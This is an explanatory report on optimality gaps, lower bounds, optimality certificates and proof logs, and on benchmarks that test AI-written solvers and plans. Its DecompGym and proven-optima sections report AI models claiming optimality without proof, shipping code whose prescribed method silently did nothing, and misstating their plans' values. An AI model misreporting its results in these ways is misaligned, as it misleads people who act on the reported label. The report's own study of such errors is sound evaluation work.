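The integrality gap is the ratio between a relaxation's value and the real optimum, with the larger number on top. The three-item example has an integrality gap of 92/75, or about 1.23, before the extra rules are added and exactly 1 afterward. Researchers also use the term for the worst ratio any problem of a given type can have.

The travelling-salesman problem, of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, has an unusually good relaxation. The relaxation gives each link between two cities a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link. The numbers on the links at each city must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each city once. The numbers on the links leading out of any smaller group of cities must add up to at least 2, which stops the tour from breaking into separate loops.

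The value of this relaxation is called the Held–Karp bound. *Approximating the Held-Karp Bound for Metric TSP in Nearly Linear Work* (2024) explains that it equals a bound Michael Held and Richard Karp derived in a different way in 1970. They started with the shortest network that joins all the cities but one without any loops, and attached the remaining city by two links. Every tour is a network of this kind, so the shortest such network is no longer than the shortest tour. Held and Karp then assigned each city a number and added it to the length of every link touching that city. A tour has exactly two links at each city, so this adds the same known amount to every tour, and subtracting that amount from the new shortest network's length leaves a valid bound. Raising a city's number adds the most length to networks with many links at that city. The best choice of numbers, like the best price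 on weight in the van, gives the same bound as the relaxation.

On typical maps, this bound is very close to the optimum. Johnson, McGeoch and Rothberg, in *Asymptotic experimental analysis for the Held-Karp traveling salesman bound*, found that the shortest tour was on average less than 0.8% longer than the bound across many kinds of random map. On a standard collection of real-world examples, it was almost always less than 2% longer. The University of Waterloo measured average differences of 0.77%, 0.80% and 0.79% on random maps with 100, 200 and 300 cities, using a sample of a million. If an AI-produced tour of a similar map is 5% longer than the bound, a better tour could probably eliminate most of that difference.

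The same bound can be much looser on an unusual map. Suppose three roads run side by side between two small triangles of streets. Each road takes ten minutes to walk and has a stop at every minute, including both ends, so there are 33 stops in all. Each side of a triangle takes one minute. The relaxation uses each road once and half of each triangle side, which totals 30 + 3 = 33 minutes. A real tour must return to its start, so it cannot cross between the triangles exactly three times. The shortest tour uses two of the roads once, goes out and back along the third, and takes 42 minutes. Measured against the 33-minute bound, its proven gap is 27.3%, even though the tour is optimal.

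As the roads get longer, the ratio approaches 4/3. *On the Integrality Ratio of the Subtour LP for Euclidean TSP* (Hougardy, 2014) showed that it can also get arbitrarily close to 4/3 when distances are straight lines between points in the plane. Many researchers conjecture that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 if no detour is shorter than the direct link. The best proven limit is only about 2 parts in 10³⁴ below 3/2, according to the reference page *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant*. For networks in which every street has the same length, *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) lowered the limit from 1.4 to 89/64, or about 1.39, the first improvement in 14 years. *The Cloven Traveling Salesman* (2025) notes that the ratio has no limit if detours can be shorter than direct links.

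These limits can also prove that a tour is bad. Suppose an AI-produced tour is 80% longer than the Held–Karp bound. If no detour is shorter than a direct link, the shortest tour is at most 50% longer than the bound, so the AI's tour is at least 1.8/1.5 = 1.2 times as long as the shortest one. Its true gap is therefore at least 20%, even though nobody has found a better tour.

Packing problems can have much looser bounds. Suppose a company has to move 100 crates of 51 kilograms each, in vans that carry 100 kilograms. A relaxation that lets the company cut up crates gives a lower bound of 5,100/100 = 51 vans. The optimal plan uses 100 vans, one per crate, so its proven gap against this bound is 49/51, or 96%. A better bound is easy to find here. Each crate weighs more than half a van's capacity, so no van can carry two, and the company needs at least 100 vans.

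Extra rules of the kind that closed the gap in the three-item example can also leave a large gap. If 100 groups want the same hall at the same hour, only one can have it. A relaxation with a "not both" rule for each pair of groups still allows each group half a booking, for a total of 50. The single rule "at most one of the 100" would lower the bound to 1.

Changing the objective can loosen a bound. *Solving a "Hard" Problem to Approximate an "Easy" One*, a study of the longest possible tours, found that the corresponding version of the Held–Karp bound was not very tight for points in the plane. For several of the larger examples, most of the remaining gap came from the upper bound rather than the tours.

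In practice, it is often unclear whether a gap remains because the plan is poor or because the bound is loose. Haslum's *Quality of Solutions to IPC5 Benchmark Problems* calculated bounds for problems from a 2006 planning competition, because comparing the entrants with one another could not show whether they were equally good or equally bad. In one set of 20 problems, where the aim was to minimise penalties for unmet preferences, the bound matched the best known plan on two problems, proving those plans optimal. On the last problem in the set, the best known plan had a penalty of about 11,282, while the bound was about 568. A competitor had produced that plan, and it was 63% better than the one known from the problem's construction, but the bound did not rule out a plan almost 20 times better.

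For some problems, no fast method can avoid loose bounds altogether unless P = NP. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, this result implies that for many problems, even a slightly better approximation than semidefinite relaxation provides is NP-hard. Semidefinite relaxation is a more powerful relative of linear relaxation that replaces yes-or-no decisions with arrows in space. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also find the 300 mutual friends. For example, when the members of a network are divided into two teams so that as many links as possible run between the teams, the semidefinite bound can be about 14% too high, and no fast method can guarantee a tighter one for every network unless P = NP.

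An AI system can also improve a bound. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new upper bounds on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space. These bounds lower the proven limit on the density of any packing, but they don't provide a denser packing.

### What a solver's "1% gap" means

If a solver returns a delivery plan that costs 100,000 euros and reports a gap of 1%, the lower bound is 99,000 euros under Gurobi's definition, which divides the difference between the plan's cost and the bound by the plan's cost. The report means that the plan is feasible and that no feasible plan costs less than 99,000 euros. There may be no plan that costs 99,000 euros, because the current plan may already be optimal. The current plan may also look very different from the best one, since two sets of routes can cost nearly the same and share almost no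 legs.

The choice of denominator makes little difference when the gap is small, but it can matter when the gap is large. For the agent's load of A alone, Gurobi's formula gives 32/60, or 53.3%, while dividing by the bound gives 34.8%. A "1% gap" in a research paper may also be a reference gap, which doesn't show how much better an unknown plan could be. Anyone given such a figure should ask for the bound itself.

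The gap is also different from the tolerance, which is the gap at which the solver is told to stop. Because the gap often falls in jumps, a run with a 1% tolerance may end with a gap well below 1%. Gurobi's manual entry for this setting, *MIPGap*, gives a default of 0.01% and describes a run that stops within it as ending "with an optimal result". A plan that costs 10 million euros could therefore be reported as optimal and cost up to 1,000 euros more than the best plan. Rounding or a bug in the solver could also make the bound wrong, though some solvers can write a record of the run for a separate program to check.

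Finally, the bound applies to the problem that the solver received, which an AI agent may have written down incorrectly. If the agent left out the customers' closing times but got the costs right, it created a relaxation. The plan may be useless, but the bound is still valid for the real problem. If the agent instead invented a rule, such as requiring every van to return by noon, the plan is still feasible, but the bound may be false. The company could receive a plan with a reported gap of 0% even though a much cheaper plan exists in which vans return in the afternoon.

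## Certificates that a plan is optimal or a goal unreachable

In the three-item example, the price of 8 euros per unit of weight was a certificate because it let the van's owner confirm the limit of 92 euros. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the term certifying algorithm for a program that produces a certificate with every answer. A separate checker receives the problem, the answer and the certificate, and accepts the answer only if the certificate proves it correct.

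One example is deciding whether the members of a network can form two teams so that every link joins members of opposite teams. If they can, the program returns the teams, and the checker looks at each link. If they can't, the program returns a loop with an odd number of links, such as three people all linked to one another. The teams would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when its length is odd. The user has to understand why an odd loop rules out a division, but not how the program found the loop or why every network that can't be divided contains one.

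If the checker accepts the certificate, the answer is right, even if the program that produced it has bugs that will make the next one wrong. A rejection means that the answer or the certificate is wrong, without showing which. The checker could have bugs too, but it is usually so much simpler than the program that people can prove it correct. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for shortest paths and maximum flows. For many other problems, nobody has found a suitable certificate.

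For a linear program, the certificate of optimality is the set of multipliers on the constraints. The checker goes through the data once, uses the multipliers to recalculate the bound in exact arithmetic, and compares it with the value of the solution. Multipliers can also prove that a problem has no solution, as *Certifying Algorithms* shows for systems of equations. For example, no numbers satisfy both *x* + *y* = 3 and 2*x* + 2*y* = 7. Multiplying the first equation by −2 and the second by 1, then adding them, gives 0 = 1, so the multipliers −2 and 1 are the certificate.

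If the problem requires whole numbers, the certificate must also include the cuts and case splits the solver used to close the remaining gap.

### Logs that a checker can replay

Suppose a company wants a Friday roster that follows four rules:

1. Ana or Ben works, or both do.
2. If Ben works, Ana works.
3. If Ana works, Ben works.
4. Ana and Ben don't both work.

No roster follows all four rules, and a log can prove this in two lines. The first line is "Ana works". To test it, the checker supposes that she doesn't. Rule 1 then forces Ben to work, and rule 2 forces Ana to work, which contradicts the supposition. The checker accepts the line and adds it to the rules. The second line is "contradiction". Since Ana works, rule 3 forces Ben to work, but rule 4 forbids it.

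Solvers for logic problems commonly write such logs in a format called DRAT. A DRAT log lists the derived rules in order and marks those the checker can delete to save memory. It may also contain rules that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that competitions for these solvers require certificates in formats of this kind.

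The logs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all share a colour. They found a colouring for *n* = 7,824, which a short program can check, and proved that none exists for *n* = 7,825. Their DRAT proof took up about 200 terabytes.

DRAT is also awkward for arguments that involve counting. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) reports that DRAT was impractical for logging arguments about whether an odd or even number of statements are true, and uses the checker VeriPB instead. VeriPB works with pseudo-Boolean rules, which are inequalities involving whole-number multiples of yes-or-no variables. Suppose three groups want the same hall, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for a group that gets it and 0 for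 a group that doesn't. The rules that no two groups can both get it are *a* + *b* ≤ 1, *b* + *c* ≤ 1 and *a* + *c* ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* ≤ 3, and halving the result gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1. The log contains only the instructions to add the three rules and divide by 2, and VeriPB carries them out.

VIPR, a format that Kevin Cheung, Ambros Gleixner and Daniel Steffy introduced in 2017, does the same for integer programs in general, including those in which some variables can take fractional values. It also records case splits. For the van with three items, a log could contain two derivations of a 75-euro limit, one assuming that item B is on board and the other assuming that it is not. The checker confirms each derivation in exact fractions, then accepts the limit without either assumption because one of them must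 hold.

Writing a log usually takes much less time than checking it. Most of the measurements for VeriPB come from MaxSAT, a type of problem in which the solver may break some rules but tries to minimize the total penalty for doing so. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), logging added a median of 10.7% to the running time, while checking took a median of 5.9 times as long as solving. For the solver in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), the medians were 19% for logging and 43 times for checking, and the researchers considered the checking too slow for practical use. Outside MaxSAT, *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) measured how long it takes to certify the simplifications that a solver makes before it starts. Checking took 15 to 22 times as long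 as producing the certificates on average, and at least 193 times as long for a quarter of the problems.

*Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) attributes the difference to the checker having to justify every step from general rules, while a solver can write down a step without working through the reasoning behind it. VeriPB can also fill in the skipped details and pass the completed log to CakePB, a second checker whose developers have formally proved it correct.

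Checking can reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The logs in the hitting-set study exposed nine occasions, on four problems, when Gurobi wrongly reported an optimum. They also exposed four wrong results from a version of the solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. However, the checker finished only 712 of the 741 logs within ten hours each, leaving the results of the other 29 unverified.

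### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

A validator can check that a plan is feasible by simulating it, so feasibility needs no separate certificate. A certificate that a plan costing 12 euros is optimal has to prove that no plan costs less than 12 euros.

The parcel delivery described earlier is small enough to do this by hand. The certificate is a table that gives every possible situation a number:

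| Parcel | Van | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At the depot | At the shop | 22 |
| At the depot | At the depot | 12 |
| In the van | At the depot | 11 |
| In the van | At the shop | 1 |
| At the shop | Anywhere | 0 |

The checker confirms that the number is 0 once the parcel is at the shop, and that no action lowers the number by more than the action costs. Loading the parcel lowers it from 12 to 11 and costs 1 euro. Driving the loaded van to the shop lowers it from 11 to 1 and costs 10. Unloading the parcel there lowers it from 1 to 0 and costs 1. Bringing an empty van back for the parcel lowers it from 22 to 12 and costs 10. Every other action raises the number or leaves it unchanged. The van and the parcel both start at the depot, where the number is 12, so any plan must lower it by 12 and costs at least 12 euros.

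A similar argument can prove that a goal is unreachable. Suppose the shop is across a river and a flood has closed the only bridge. The certificate is the set of all situations in which the van and the parcel are on the depot's side. The checker confirms that the set contains the starting situation, that no action leads out of it, and that the parcel is not at the shop in any situation in the set. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert developed certificates for unsolvable planning tasks in 2017 and 2018. Real tasks have far too many situations to list, so these certificates describe sets of them with logical formulas.

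*Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) tries two ways of extending this work to optimality. One turns the question about cost into a question about reachability by adding a running total of cost to the task and forbidding every action that would bring the total to or above the cost of the known plan. In the parcel example, the total is 11 euros after loading and driving. Unloading would bring it to 12, so it is forbidden and the goal is unreachable. An existing type of unsolvability certificate can prove this.

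The method works for any planner, but it can turn an easy task into a very hard one. Suppose 20 lights each have their own switch, and the goal is to turn them all on. A good planner finds the best plan after examining 20 situations. To prove that 19 switches aren't enough, the same planner has to examine 1,048,555 situations, because it no longer has a useful estimate of how far away the goal is. The certificate also covers only the rewritten task, so a bug in the rewriting step would go undetected.

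Mugdan and colleagues developed an alternative that keeps the original task and uses the planner's reasoning. Its rules derive lower limits on the remaining cost for sets of situations. For example, suppose a situation allows two actions. One costs 6 and leads to a situation where the remaining cost is at least 2, and the other costs 4 and leads to one where it is at least 5. The remaining cost from the starting situation is then at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5.

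The tests used tasks from past planning competitions. A planner that searched without any estimate of the remaining cost solved 700 tasks. The version that wrote certificates produced them for 620, and the checker confirmed 607. With a simple estimate called h-max, the planner solved 793 tasks, the certificate-writing version produced 652 certificates, and the checker confirmed 558. More tasks were lost with h-max because the certificate needed a separate argument for every situation that the estimate had ruled out. Writing certificates made both planners about ten times slower on average. All the losses came from running out of time or memory, and the checker found no wrong claim of optimality.

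Dold and colleagues adapted these certificates to VeriPB's pseudo-Boolean rules. Their certificate describes a set of pairs, each made up of a situation and the amount spent so far. In the parcel example, the set could contain every pair in which the amount spent plus the number in the table is at least 12. VeriPB replays proofs that the set contains the starting situation with nothing spent, that no action leads out of the set, and that no pair in it reaches the goal for less than 12 euros. The verifier also confirms that the inequalities correctly describe the original task. The method covers some planning techniques that were difficult for the earlier one. They proved that logging slows the planners they studied by at most a constant factor, but didn't measure that factor.

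Anyone who relies on such a certificate also relies on the theorem that a valid certificate guarantees the bound. Traytel (2026) produced a computer-checked proof of this theorem for the format of Dold and colleagues in *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote this proof with Traytel's guidance, and Claude Fable 5 formalised the rest of the paper with little help.

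A better format probably cannot make every certificate small. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues proved in *Is This a Good Decision?* that even deciding whether a given action can begin an optimal plan is PSPACE-complete, and so as hard in the worst case as finding the whole plan. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If every correct claim of this kind had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, PSPACE would equal NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

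### One proof for a whole family of tasks

A planner can use a single proof that covers all tasks of the same kind instead of a new certificate for each one. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes a heuristic, a formula that estimates the remaining cost from any situation. The standard search method A* is certain to find an optimal plan, if one exists, as long as the heuristic never overestimates this cost. The agent must therefore also prove in Lean that its heuristic never overestimates.

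In one family of tasks, a lift takes passengers to their floors, and every move, boarding or exit counts as one action. The agent's heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger in the lift, and one for each other floor where the lift still has to stop. Suppose the lift is at floor 1 with a passenger for floor 5, and another passenger is waiting at floor 3 to go to floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The best plan also takes five actions: move to 3, let the second passenger board, move to 5, and let each passenger out. The proof uses the same two conditions as the parcel table, that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action adds to the plan's total, which here is one.

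GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and a valid proof for all 13 families tested, taking an average of 70 minutes and costing an average of $17.30 per family. With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that provides no such proof. More than half of this lead came from one family, in which a worker can run out of usable spanners and the agent's heuristic detects when that has happened.

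The proofs rest on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no two blocks sit directly on top of the same block. LeanPlan tests the assumptions before each search and refuses any task that fails, which happened three times in the 1,170 tests. The tests also exposed an error in a published competition task that listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. LeanPlan cannot certify that a goal is unreachable. Users also have to trust the program that reads the task and the Lean definitions of what the planning language means. As with any certificate, the guarantee covers only the task as encoded.

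### Claims of optimality without proof

Many solvers label a solution "optimal" but provide no certificate. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models write solvers that justify this label. It gave 12 models 81 problems from nine families, including warehouse location, packing and shift scheduling. For each problem, a model had to write a solver that used a prescribed method of breaking the problem into parts. The solver had to finish within 60 seconds and return a feasible solution within 1% of the optimum, which Cheng and colleagues had calculated with Gurobi. GPT-6 Astra also read each solver's code to check whether it used the prescribed method and proved any optimality it claimed.

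The models passed all the tests on 853 of 972 first attempts, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed on every problem. The audit rejected 108 of the 1,429 attempts, including retries, though 93 of those 108 had passed every check on their output. It rejected 96 mainly for claiming optimality without proof, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 92 of these solvers. In another eight, the code included the prescribed method, but the method did nothing. Six of those eight solvers compared an infinite starting limit with itself and so stopped, as if finished, before solving any of the parts. In the remaining four rejected attempts, a shortcut such as a simple packing rule produced the solution.

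Nearly all the unproven claims involved column generation, a method often used for cutting stock, where a factory must fill orders for short pieces of material by cutting up as few long pieces as possible. A pattern is one way to cut up a long piece. There may be too many patterns to list, so the solver starts with a few and finds the best way to combine them, allowing fractions. This calculation also gives each ordered length a value, measured in long pieces. The solver then looks for a new pattern whose pieces are together worth more than one long piece, adds it and repeats. When no such pattern exists, the fractional result is a lower bound on the number of long pieces needed. Finally, the solver finds the best whole-number combination of the patterns it has collected.

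That last result may not be optimal. Suppose the long pieces are 10 metres and the factory needs one piece of 5 metres and one of 3. The solver starts with two patterns, which cut a long piece into either two 5-metre pieces or three 3-metre pieces. The best fractional combination uses half of the first pattern and a third of the second, or 5/6 of a long piece. The prices are therefore 1/2 for a 5-metre piece and 1/3 for a 3-metre piece. No pattern is worth more than 1 at these prices, so the solver stops collecting patterns. It needs two long pieces if it uses its two patterns in whole numbers, and Gurobi correctly reports that this is optimal for those patterns. But one long piece is enough, because a 5-metre piece and a 3-metre piece can both be cut from it. The solver never collected the pattern that does this because it is worth only 5/6.

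The solver can avoid the false claim by rounding the fractional result up to a whole number. Here 5/6 rounds up to 1, which is less than 2, so the solver has a feasible solution but has not proved it optimal.

In one of the benchmark's cutting-stock problems, Claude Sonnet 5's first solver used 87 long pieces of 247 centimetres each and reported that this was optimal. The answer was correct, but the audit rejected the solver because it had relied on Gurobi's report, which covered only the collected patterns. After reading the auditor's explanation, the model revised the code to report optimality only if the search for patterns had finished and the fractional result rounded up to 87. The audit accepted the new solver, although its output was identical to the first one's, so checking the output alone could not have distinguished them. When the model started afresh without the explanation, it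 repeated the mistake in all ten attempts.

Cheng and colleagues failed solutions that a model called optimal without proof, even though those solutions were usually good. They argue that people act on the label, for instance by ending their search for a better solution. If they had ignored the missing proof when a solution was otherwise acceptable, Claude Sonnet 5 would have passed 66 problems on its first attempt instead of 46, and no other model would have gained more than one. They also instructed every model to write "feasible" when it had no proof, and did not penalise that label. The benchmark's own reference solvers used it on 27 of the 81 problems, although 24 of those solutions were optimal.

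The auditor is one of the 12 language models under test. Cheng and colleagues read its explanation for every rejection but did not recheck the code to confirm the verdicts. They also did not review the solvers it accepted, so its false-acceptance rate is unknown. For the cutting-stock claims, a certificate could replace much of this judgement. If a solver output its final prices, a checker could confirm that no pattern is worth more than one long piece, add up the value of the orders and round the total up, without reading the solver's code.

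## Comparing a plan with the best solution available

Suppose an AI agent's delivery plan costs 4,000 euros, and the best lower bound anyone can prove is 2,500 euros. The true gap could be anything from 0% to 60%, which is too wide to be much use. An evaluator then usually finds another plan for the same deliveries and compares the costs. If the other plan costs 3,900 euros, the reference gap is 2.6%, and the true gap is at least that large. How much larger it might be depends on where the other plan came from.

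### A solver with a time limit

The easiest reference to get is the best solution a good solver finds in a fixed time. *FrontierOR* (2026) uses this method for 180 planning problems taken from published research, such as routing, scheduling and choosing sites for facilities. An AI model reads a plain-language description of each problem and writes a program to solve it. The program then has one hour on a single processor core for each of five large examples. Gurobi, the reference solver, gets the same time and hardware.

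The benchmark scores each feasible plan by its signed gap, the reference gap to Gurobi's plan, which can be negative. A plan passes the quality test if its signed gap is at most 1%. If Gurobi's plan costs 100,000 euros, plans costing 101,000, 100,000 and 80,000 euros have signed gaps of 1%, 0% and −20%, so all three pass.

A negative gap means that the program found a better plan than Gurobi did. This can happen because on 471 of the 900 examples, Gurobi found a feasible plan but ran out of time before proving it optimal. The median gap between Gurobi's plan and its lower bound on these examples was 24.3%. At that gap, a Gurobi plan costing 100,000 euros has a lower bound of 75,700 euros. If an AI-written program finds a plan for 95,000 euros, its signed gap is −5%, but the plan could still cost as much as 25.5% more than the optimal one. On the other 429 examples, Gurobi proved its plan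 optimal to within 0.01%. A gap well below zero on one of those would point to a mistake, such as a rule missing from the program that checks feasibility.

A time-limited solver therefore makes an AI's plan look better than it is, and the effect can be largest on the hardest problems. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 12 models tested, passed the quality test at least as fast as Gurobi on 39% of all examples. On a subset of 50 harder problems, its rate was 51%, even though a smaller share of its plans was feasible. Gurobi used nearly the whole hour on almost all of these problems, so the model's programs had more time and often a weaker plan to match.

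*FrontierOR* also compares plans with a stronger reference than Gurobi, the researchers' own versions of the specialised algorithms from the 180 source papers. Against these, Claude Fable 5's success rate fell from 39% to 22% on the full set and from 51% to 20% on the harder problems. Most of the drop came from speed, because the share of its plans that passed on quality alone fell only from 60% to 58% on the full set. By contrast, loosening the threshold from 1% to 10% with Gurobi as the reference would have raised the success rate only from 39% to 43%. The specialised algorithms don't always find the best solution either. They came within 1% of Gurobi's result, or beat it, on only 79% of examples, and some of the rewritten versions may be weaker than the originals.

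A comparison of this kind is still useful to someone who would otherwise use the solver's plan, however far both plans are from the optimum. In one scheduling problem, an AI system revised a program whose plans had been 8.4% to 13.5% worse than those of the solver Gurobi, and the new plans were better than Gurobi's on all four test examples.

### Optima that a solver has proved

An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by keeping only the examples that a solver finishes. The reference gap then equals the true gap, apart from the solver's small tolerance. Tso and colleagues built their 200 planning tasks this way. Among feasible plans, the median gap was 0.03% for factory production, 9.85% for vehicle routes and 9.41% for facility locations. The best of the 102 feasible location plans was 0.80% worse than the optimum.

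A weaker reference could have hidden these differences. If the evaluators had compared the median vehicle-routing plan with one 9% above the optimum, they would have measured a gap of only 0.8%.

The evaluator also has to calculate the value of the AI's plan independently. Each of the six models misstated its plan's value on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro reported 2.3 times the true value.

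A test that relies on proven optima leaves out every task the solver couldn't finish. A company may need the most help with those tasks, since it could run the solver on the others. An AI system might do worse on the unfinished tasks because there are more possible plans to search. It might also do better relative to the available alternatives, as Claude Fable 5 did when Gurobi ran out of time.

Ojaghi and colleagues report unfinished cases separately and leave them out of any claim about exact gaps. They call a plan optimal only if the solver reports success with a gap of zero. Their experiment tested rules for deciding which requests to admit to a data network and how to route them. A computer search adjusted ten numbers in the rules, without using a language model. In 150 test cases with proven optima, the resulting rules averaged 95.8% of the optimal value, with each admitted request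 weighted by priority. A simple rule that served the highest priorities first averaged 94.0%.

Because the optimum was known, we can see that the simple rule left only 6 percentage points to gain and the search recovered 1.8 of them. Comparing only the two rules would have shown an improvement of about 2%, but not how much more was possible. Limiting claims about true gaps to problems with a known optimum would exclude 471 of the 900 examples in *FrontierOR*. For a benchmark of hard problems, reporting results for the two groups separately makes more sense than discarding the larger one.

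### The best solution on record

For a well-known problem, the reference can be the best plan anyone has found. Its quality depends on how hard people have tried to find a better one. The 39 unproven records in the collection of 100 routing problems have stood for years and are probably very good. But contestants repeatedly broke the records for the larger problems released in 2026, so a plan that matched a record on the first day of the contest might have looked poor by the last day.

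At the 2006 planning competition, no optimal planner solved most of the problems. Besides calculating the bounds described earlier, Haslum searched after the event for optimal plans and for plans better than the best known ones.

In one set of problems, robotic rovers could choose which goals to pursue. Each goal had a value, each journey had a cost, and the aim was to maximise total value minus total cost. Haslum started with the best known plan and checked whether any selection of goals could be achieved at a low enough cost to beat it. The largest problem had 22 goals, which gave more than four million possible selections. For most problems, lower bounds on cost ruled out enough selections that only a few hundred needed a full search. Whenever a search found a better plan, that plan became the new one to beat. If no selection could beat the current plan, that plan was optimal.

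This method proved a plan optimal for 16 of the 20 problems. The competition scored plans by a penalty, with lower being better, and for the other four problems the best known penalty was 2.4% to 20.7% above the lower bound.

The results also show that a weak reference can mislead. The organisers' method of constructing each problem also produced a feasible plan. For one problem, that plan had a penalty of 4,672, while the optimum turned out to be 945. A plan with a penalty of 1,200 would have scored 74% lower than the reference but still 27% higher than the optimum.

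Knowing the optimum also helped to explain the planners' mistakes. All three planners that entered this part of the competition found some optimal plans. When SGPlan and Yochan did not find an optimal plan, they had usually chosen the same or nearly the same goals as the best known plan, but used inefficient sequences of actions to achieve them. Comparing the entrants only with one another could not have shown this.

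In another set, a factory made one product at a time, and each order took up a storage space from when its first product was made until its last was made. The aim was to find the production sequence that needed the fewest spaces. SGPlan matched the best known result on all but one of the 30 problems, and 28 of the best known results are proven optimal. On one of the two unproven problems, SGPlan had set the record, using one space fewer than the previous best solution. But its plans were not especially good when the objective was to finish quickly or to leave out as few requested products as possible. A record on one objective is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same factory.

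Haslum warns that the competition's problems were artificial and that some had flaws. In four of the problems about leaving out products, the organisers meant to provide too little storage to fill every order, but they didn't know the minimum number of spaces needed and set the limit too high. The optimal penalty was therefore zero, so calculating a percentage gap would require dividing by zero.

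### Optima known from a formula

For some problems, a mathematical argument gives the optimum even when no solver can find it in a reasonable time. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle about towers of blocks. A robot hand can hold one block at a time. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down.

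In one problem, block 3 has to end up on top of block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3, and three blocks in another tower cover block 16. These ten blocks and block 3 all have to move, so any plan needs at least 11 moves, or 22 actions. A plan that puts the ten covering blocks on the table and then stacks block 3 on block 16 takes 22 actions, so it is optimal.

The same argument works for taller goal towers if each starting tower contains at most one of the needed blocks. The best plan takes two actions for each block covering a needed one, plus two for each block in the goal tower except the lowest, which stays where it is.

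The model received the rules, one solved example and the starting position as a shuffled list of facts, such as which block was on which. It could reason at length before answering but had no solver. The validator VAL checked each plan. The researchers compared Gemini with LAMA, a planner that accepts plans that may not be optimal in order to find them faster, and gave LAMA 60 seconds per problem. They used four sets of problems:

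| Set | What makes the problems harder | Problems | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: optimal | LAMA: valid plans | LAMA: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Taller towers, one block to reach | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Harvest | More towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | More towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, towers and goals together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |

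In the Harvest set, LAMA solved no problem with more than 24 towers, while Gemini found an optimal plan of 766 actions for a problem with 104. When the researchers disguised the blocks as points in a network and renamed the actions, Gemini still found optimal plans for 14 of the 33 Grand Challenge problems, which makes it less likely that the model was just repeating familiar solutions.

Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model follows the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". Its valid plans in the High Towers and Grand Challenge sets were all optimal, but the conclusion does not hold for the Harvest sets, where one valid plan took 456 actions although 268 were enough. The model also failed to produce a valid plan for most of the Harvest problems. The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, but the detailed results list 14 successes out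 of 43 and 18 out of 50, or 33% and 36%.

The comparison with LAMA also depends on the time limit, since LAMA might have solved more problems or found shorter plans in a longer run. On an Interleaved Harvest problem with 12 towers, Gemini's plan took 182 actions and LAMA's took 260. Gemini's gap was −30% when measured against LAMA's plan, but its true gap was about 20% because the optimal plan took 152 actions. With eight or ten towers, LAMA's plans were optimal and Gemini's were longer.

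Without the formula, nobody could have measured most of these true gaps. The optimal search method A*, using a heuristic called LM-Cut, solved only one of the 174 problems within 60 seconds, the easiest High Towers problem.

A formula for the optimum often exists only because the problem has a simple structure. In the first three kinds of problem that obey the one-block-per-tower rule, a planner can reach the optimum by uncovering the goal blocks and then stacking them in order. When two goal blocks share a tower, the best plan has to move some blocks straight to the goal tower while uncovering others. In these problems, the researchers had to change their formula, and 13 of Gemini's 18 valid plans were between 20% and 46% longer than necessary. A small gap on problems with a known formula may therefore show that the model has learned the right method, but it is weak evidence of how well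 the model plans delivery routes, for which no such method is known.

### Optima built into the problem

A researcher can also start with a solution and build a problem for which it must be optimal. Chang, Cong and Xie, in *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms*, did this for chip placement, the task of arranging a chip's components so that the wires between them are short. They called their examples PEKO, for "placement example with known optimal wirelength".

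Each wire connection joins two or more components. Its length is estimated as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that encloses their centres. Suppose nine equal components form a three-by-three grid, with neighbours one unit apart. The researcher adds six connections between pairs of neighbours, each with a length of 1. Two more connections join three components each, and another two join four each. Each of these four connections fits within a two-by-two block of components, so it has a length of 2. The total length is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14.

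No arrangement can shorten any of these connections, because two components cannot be closer than neighbours, and three or four cannot fit in a smaller rectangle. The original arrangement is therefore optimal. The researcher then hides the positions and gives a placement program only the list of connections.

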